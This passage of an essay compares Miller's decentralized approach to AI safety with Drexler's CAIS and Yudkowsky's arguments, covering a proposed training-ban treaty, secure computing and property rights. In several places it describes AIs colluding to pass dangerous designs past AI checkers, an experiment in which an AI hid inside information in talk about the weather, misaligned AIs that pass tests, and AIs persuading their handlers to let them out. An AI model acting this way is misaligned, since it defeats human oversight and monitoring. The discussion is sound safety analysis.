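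Drexler says explicitly that his model fits both centralized and decentralized development, and that centralization might even help governments keep control. Miller and his co-authors can't accept centralization so readily. They use CAIS more narrowly, to argue that a single all-purpose AGI is less worth building. That argument would discourage a company that wants better products, but probably not a ruler who wants to dominate everyone else.

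### Would agents beat services?

Richard Ngo, who discussed CAIS with Drexler several times, calls the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but is sceptical about many of the conclusions. One common reason for scepticism is commercial. Someone who wants to be rich may well prefer an AI that accepts the order "make me money" to separate research, drafting and trading services that keep asking for instructions. Such an AI is close to the open-ended agent that Drexler considers unnecessary. A firm that lets its AIs decide might also outpace one whose managers read every proposal.

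Drexler answers the point about convenience by saying that one service can coordinate all the others, so the client need only deal with one. He answers the point about speed by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. In battles and markets, people will feel pressure to let AI make the quick decisions, but in strategy quality matters more than speed, and people can take the time to choose among options that AIs have prepared. He also expects senior decision-makers to hold on to their authority, which is fairly persuasive about generals and chief executives but less so about the sleeping investor, who would gladly give that authority away.

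Drexler returned to the subject in 2025 in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, with essays such as *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares a system of AIs to the kind of institution that sends spacecraft to the Moon. In such an institution, some teams propose plans, others criticize them, leaders choose among them, and units carry out the pieces within a budget. Nobody involved understands the whole project. Drexler argues that AIs could fill all these roles, and that a bounded task gives an AI no reason to seize resources, because doing the job well means using fewer of them. He accepts that a system with unbounded goals would tend to seek power, but denies that high ability has to come with such goals, since developers train models to perform tasks and not to survive.

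Drexler drew a similar contrast in *The open agency model*, and a reader objected that a developer could give a single agent a deadline and a budget too. The objection seems right. It weakens the case for splitting abilities among many systems, but it supports Drexler's claim that an AI can be very capable without being ambitious. Others have found the recent essays vague. One reader, commenting on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, complained that an overview of the series offered "vague big metaphors that fail to explain anything mechanistically".

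Events since 2019 have only partly matched CAIS. Drexler expected broad ability to come from many specialized systems, but a few general models took over translation, programming and much else. In his June 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he writes that even being a generalist becomes a specialized role, which rather stretches the meaning of "specialized". But developers mostly use these models for assigned tasks, and often divide a large job among many copies with different roles, much as he predicted. People may still ask for open-ended agents once they trust them to run unsupervised.

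### Will one developer pull away?

Miller's scheme fails if one developer gets far enough ahead, whether it sells services or agents. CAIS is only partly reassuring, because a company could still suddenly outpace the world even if no single machine does. Drexler warns that wide gaps could open between the leader and everyone else if progress accelerates steeply and the tools behind it are proprietary.

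In 2019 he saw pressures both toward and against concentration. Many independent groups were doing AI research, and he found it hard to imagine any one system being more capable than the rest of the world's AI combined. But he expected automation to favour large companies with their own integrated tools. A world led by a few companies would be very different from one in which every AI is a minor player, even if no company ever held most of the world's AI.

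Fast improvement doesn't by itself produce a runaway leader. If every laboratory's AI doubled in efficiency every six months, a laboratory six months behind would always be half as efficient as the leader. The leader's relative advantage would grow if it improved faster than the rest, perhaps because it kept its best AI systems for research to itself. Outsiders might not notice, since a laboratory could use its best system for research without revealing it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists secretly developed abilities among the reasons nobody can be confident of winning an AI race. For the same reason, nobody could be sure that a rival wasn't already well ahead.

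How long a lead must be to become dangerous depends on how quickly AI could change the physical world. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that a population of superhuman AIs would probably invent things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two, and urges people to think harder about what building such things would take. If Cotra is right, a lead of several months might let the leader dominate everyone else. If mines, factories and slow experiments held the leader back for decades, its rivals would have time to catch up.

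## Where Miller and Yudkowsky part

Yudkowsky thinks it matters very little which developer pulls ahead, because he expects any superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, including its makers.

Yudkowsky's reasoning starts with how developers train AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. A system that shares its makers' aims will pass their tests, but so will one that has other aims and knows it is being tested. He compares this with evolution, which shaped people by how many descendants they left, yet people invented contraception once they were clever enough. He expects an AI's behaviour to depart from its training in much the same way, probably around the time it becomes powerful enough to be dangerous.

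Such an AI wouldn't need to hate people to kill them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest that it might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded.

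Engineers normally learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky thinks nobody would survive a failure to align a superintelligence. He expects that people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. In 2022 he wrote that he would accept a sufficiently useful AGI if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

If Yudkowsky is right, spreading the technology among many owners gives more people the chance to make a fatal mistake. Miller would rely on the other AIs to stop a bad one, but Yudkowsky expects those to be misaligned too, for the same reasons.

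### From a pivotal act to a treaty

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't simply decide not to build AGI. Chips were widely available and algorithms kept improving, so if the strongest developers held back, weaker ones would build it later unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He saw no prospect of that, so he wanted a pivotal act.

Neither the 2017 paper nor the AI chapter of *Gaming the Future* mentions pivotal acts by name, but Miller's objection is easy to infer from his case against unilateral takeover. He would object that a pivotal act gives one group unchecked power, even if only for a while, and gives its rivals a reason to strike first.

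By 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for an international ban on large training runs. He wrote in *Time* magazine that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current state, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long. The ban amounts to the worldwide halt he had thought unavailable a year earlier. It removes much of Miller's likely objection, since governments would act openly and without needing a superintelligence, though somebody would still have to enforce the ban.

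### Who would enforce a ban?

Miller argues that a pause would make a singleton more likely, according to the organizers' description of the 2025 debate, which Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* reproduces. This could happen in at least two ways. The body enforcing the pause might become the dominant power, or somebody might secretly violate it and face no rivals of similar strength.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues illustrates how much power the enforcers would need. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many to train its V3 model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Members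 would also restrict research into better training methods, including ways of training AI on scattered computers, which would close off one technical route to the decentralized world Miller wants.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, members could impose sanctions if anyone tried to build superintelligence anyway. As a last resort, they could launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities, even in countries that had never signed. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous agreement and review any such attack.

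This isn't quite a singleton, because each of the two governments would have a veto and the coalition would have no army of its own. Miller generally likes arrangements in which powerful parties can block one another. But if the two governments agreed, every other country would find it very hard to restrain them. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the present course creates more.

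MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would spread the power among more countries. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority. The United States or China could therefore be outvoted on a matter it considered vital, so either might refuse to join. In the annotations, MIRI acknowledges that more centralization requires more trust. It also points out that Iran, under its 2015 nuclear deal, agreed to keep its working centrifuges at only two sites, and that Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. MIRI counts this vulnerability as an advantage of gathering chips in a few places, because other states could more easily destroy the chips of a country that cheated, but a government deciding whether to sign might see it as a reason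 not to.

Miller can't consistently object to worldwide enforcement itself, because his own active shield would need an effective monopoly of force. It would also have to detect dangerous work in small laboratories, which are much harder to find than data centres. His objection has to be about who controls the enforcement and whether anyone could escape it.

The evidence on escape is mixed. Peterson and colleagues credit non-proliferation treaties with helping to prevent the use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945. But they also argue that a weapons programme could stay hidden, since the illegal drug trade has survived decades of policing. Four countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty have acquired nuclear weapons, and if Yudkowsky is right, even one unauthorized superintelligence would be too many.

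Large collections of AI chips are easier to find than drugs, partly because so few companies can make the chips. But better algorithms would let a cheat use fewer chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that this could weaken the agreement. A ban that lasted for decades would probably need steadily more intrusive policing. Miller is therefore probably right about a ban that fails, since the first successful cheat might have no serious competitors. A ban that worked would prevent an AI singleton, but it would also give a few governments a great deal of power for a long time. Whether it would be worthwhile depends largely on what would happen to people in a world with many superintelligences.

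### Would the AIs check one another?

Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the 20 would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, because they could make agreements that humans can't join.

One of Yudkowsky's examples has an AI that designs nanotechnology and another that checks the designs. Suppose the designer secretly wants as many staples as possible and the checker as many paperclips. The designer could commit to giving the checker half the universe if the checker passes a dangerous design. A human could make the same promise, but the checker couldn't verify it by reading the human's code. If the checker can examine the designer's code and confirm that the designer will keep the bargain, both AIs do better than they would by serving people.

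A version of the prisoner's dilemma is a simple mathematical model of this. In the standard game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In this version, the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate with me". Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both will find the proof and cooperate, even though the rule looks circular. A program that would betray them couldn't exploit the rule, because they would find no proof that it would cooperate. The debate's organizers link to a paper on this, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

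The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), objects in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* that source code is the last thing he would show someone he was negotiating with. An AI might get around this by proving one fact about its code and keeping the rest private. A bigger difficulty is that current AIs are enormous neural networks, and nobody can prove much about what they will do. Superintelligences might manage such proofs, or might write simpler programs to carry out their bargains. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for very advanced AIs than for the first ones Miller would want to bring into society.

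Miller and his co-authors take the danger seriously. In the AI chapter of their book, Foresight Institute warns against AIs "out-cooperating humans" because they are better able to make binding commitments. The chapter also describes an experiment by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. They gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, and said it could talk about the weather. When someone asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. People found the remark cryptic, but a second AI worked out the warning and based its investment advice on it.

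The researchers had set up the situation, so the experiment is evidence that AIs can pass secrets, not that they would choose to combine against people. It still weakens the case for having AIs watch one another, because watchers who can talk privately can agree to ignore what they see. On the podcast that carried Miller's talk in Foresight Institute's *Paperclips and Pyramids*, Schroeder de Witt asked how to design systems in which undetectable actions can't do unacceptable damage. This is close to Miller's principle of least authority, which limits what an AI can do regardless of what it has agreed with others. But the two AIs in Yudkowsky's example need only the authority their owners gave them, one to submit a design and the other to approve it.

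### Inheritance Day

Miller and Yudkowsky spent about half an hour of their debate on coalitions, human exclusion and bargaining power, according to timings reproduced by Lifeboat Foundation. Bargaining power is a problem for Miller's case even if the AIs never conspire, because he and his co-authors expect human labour to lose most of its economic value.

Peterson and colleagues' answer is to make sure that people own something. They take up Drexler's proposal for an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of all unclaimed resources in space. They expect this to meet less political opposition than continual redistribution, because it would happen only once and nobody would have to give up anything they already owned. It would also avoid a wasteful race to occupy territory. They would put most of each share in trust and release it gradually, since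 almost nobody has experience of managing such property.

Even a small share might be enough. The authors cite Robin Hanson's scenario of an economy that doubles within weeks. If the economy doubled every four weeks, $100 that grew with it would be worth about $820,000 after a year. They also cite Jaan Tallinn's calculation that one galaxy out of a hundred billion would give each living person about 50 star systems. But they have no settled way of dividing space equally, because people would value the same share differently.

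A more serious problem is that property rights protect owners only if they are enforced. The argument relies on the Coase theorem, an economic result that says resources will end up in efficient use whoever owns them at the start, provided property rights are clear and trading costs nothing. The theorem assumes that everyone respects those rights, but a coalition of AIs strong enough to ignore them could take a galaxy without paying its owner.

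Miller could reply that AIs would respect human property to protect their own. If the strong can rob the weakest owner, the next weakest has reason to fear being robbed next. This gives parties who can't be sure of one another a good reason for restraint. But AIs that could verify one another's commitments might agree to protect only those who can make such commitments. They could then take everything people owned without threatening any member of the group.

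People might lose power even if AIs obeyed property law. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and economies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI took over those roles, people could lose influence gradually, without a coup or conspiracy. Inheritance Day would help with the economic part of this, but it would do less to make a government listen to citizens it no longer needed.

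### Can security hold?

Many of Miller's proposals depend on computers that even a superintelligence can't break into. His best example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do). Its developers have a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Peterson and colleagues add that seL4 survived a full-scale simulated attack that no other software had withstood.

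They argue that security of this kind doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence. If a proof covers every possible input, there is no input that breaks the system, however clever the attacker is. Yudkowsky grants something similar for very simple domains such as tic-tac-toe, where he says a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human. But he doubts that the real world is ever that simple.

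Hardware is one reason for doubt. Foresight Institute's *ASI Risks* lists Rowhammer, a weakness in some memory chips, among the debate's topics. A program that repeatedly reads the same row of memory can disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and change the data there, including data it has no permission to access. The proof about the software would still be valid, but the machine would no longer behave as the proof assumes.

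Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that seL4's security depends on an accurate model of the hardware, and they worry that a manufacturer could build in a secret trap door. They suggest an open-source processor with a randomly arranged layout on each chip, so that nobody could corrupt most of the chips without the changes showing under a microscope. But this processor would be at least ten times slower than an ordinary chip, and they say that even a 3% overhead makes wide adoption of a security measure very unlikely. Geohot similarly thinks that programmers who write no bugs are working too slowly to compete. AI has since become much better at writing machine-checked proofs, which may reduce the time needed to write bug-free software.

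People are harder to secure than chips. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence on an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to let it out. Peterson and colleagues find "this degree of human gullibility" implausible and propose experiments to measure it. This is one of their weaker replies, because the AI would need to persuade only one person once, and an owner might connect it to the internet without being tricked, just to make it more useful. Even a perfectly contained AI could design a drug with a hidden harmful effect. The security would work as intended, but people could still be harmed because they trusted the design.

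In 2017 the same authors also warned that attackers could build software that finds new flaws in its target while in contact with it. They thought such software would probably arrive before AGI, and that existing computer systems would not survive it.

They saw one benefit in it, which is that attacks of this kind would hit insecure systems of every size early on. Small software projects can otherwise neglect security while attackers concentrate on bigger targets. But the attacks might also destroy so much software, and do so much economic damage, that people would struggle to build anything safer.

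But defenders can use flaw-finding software too. If they run it on their own systems and install the fixes before attackers strike, the old systems could last longer than the authors expected. If they are slow to install the fixes, the software helps the attackers more than the defenders.

Peterson and colleagues hoped that secure systems would grow alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers did with mainframes. They thought smart contracts might be the start of this, because thieves soon expose the insecure ones. But they expected a major breach to make companies spend more on familiar methods instead. Successful patching could also delay the change, since owners have less reason to replace old systems that keep running.
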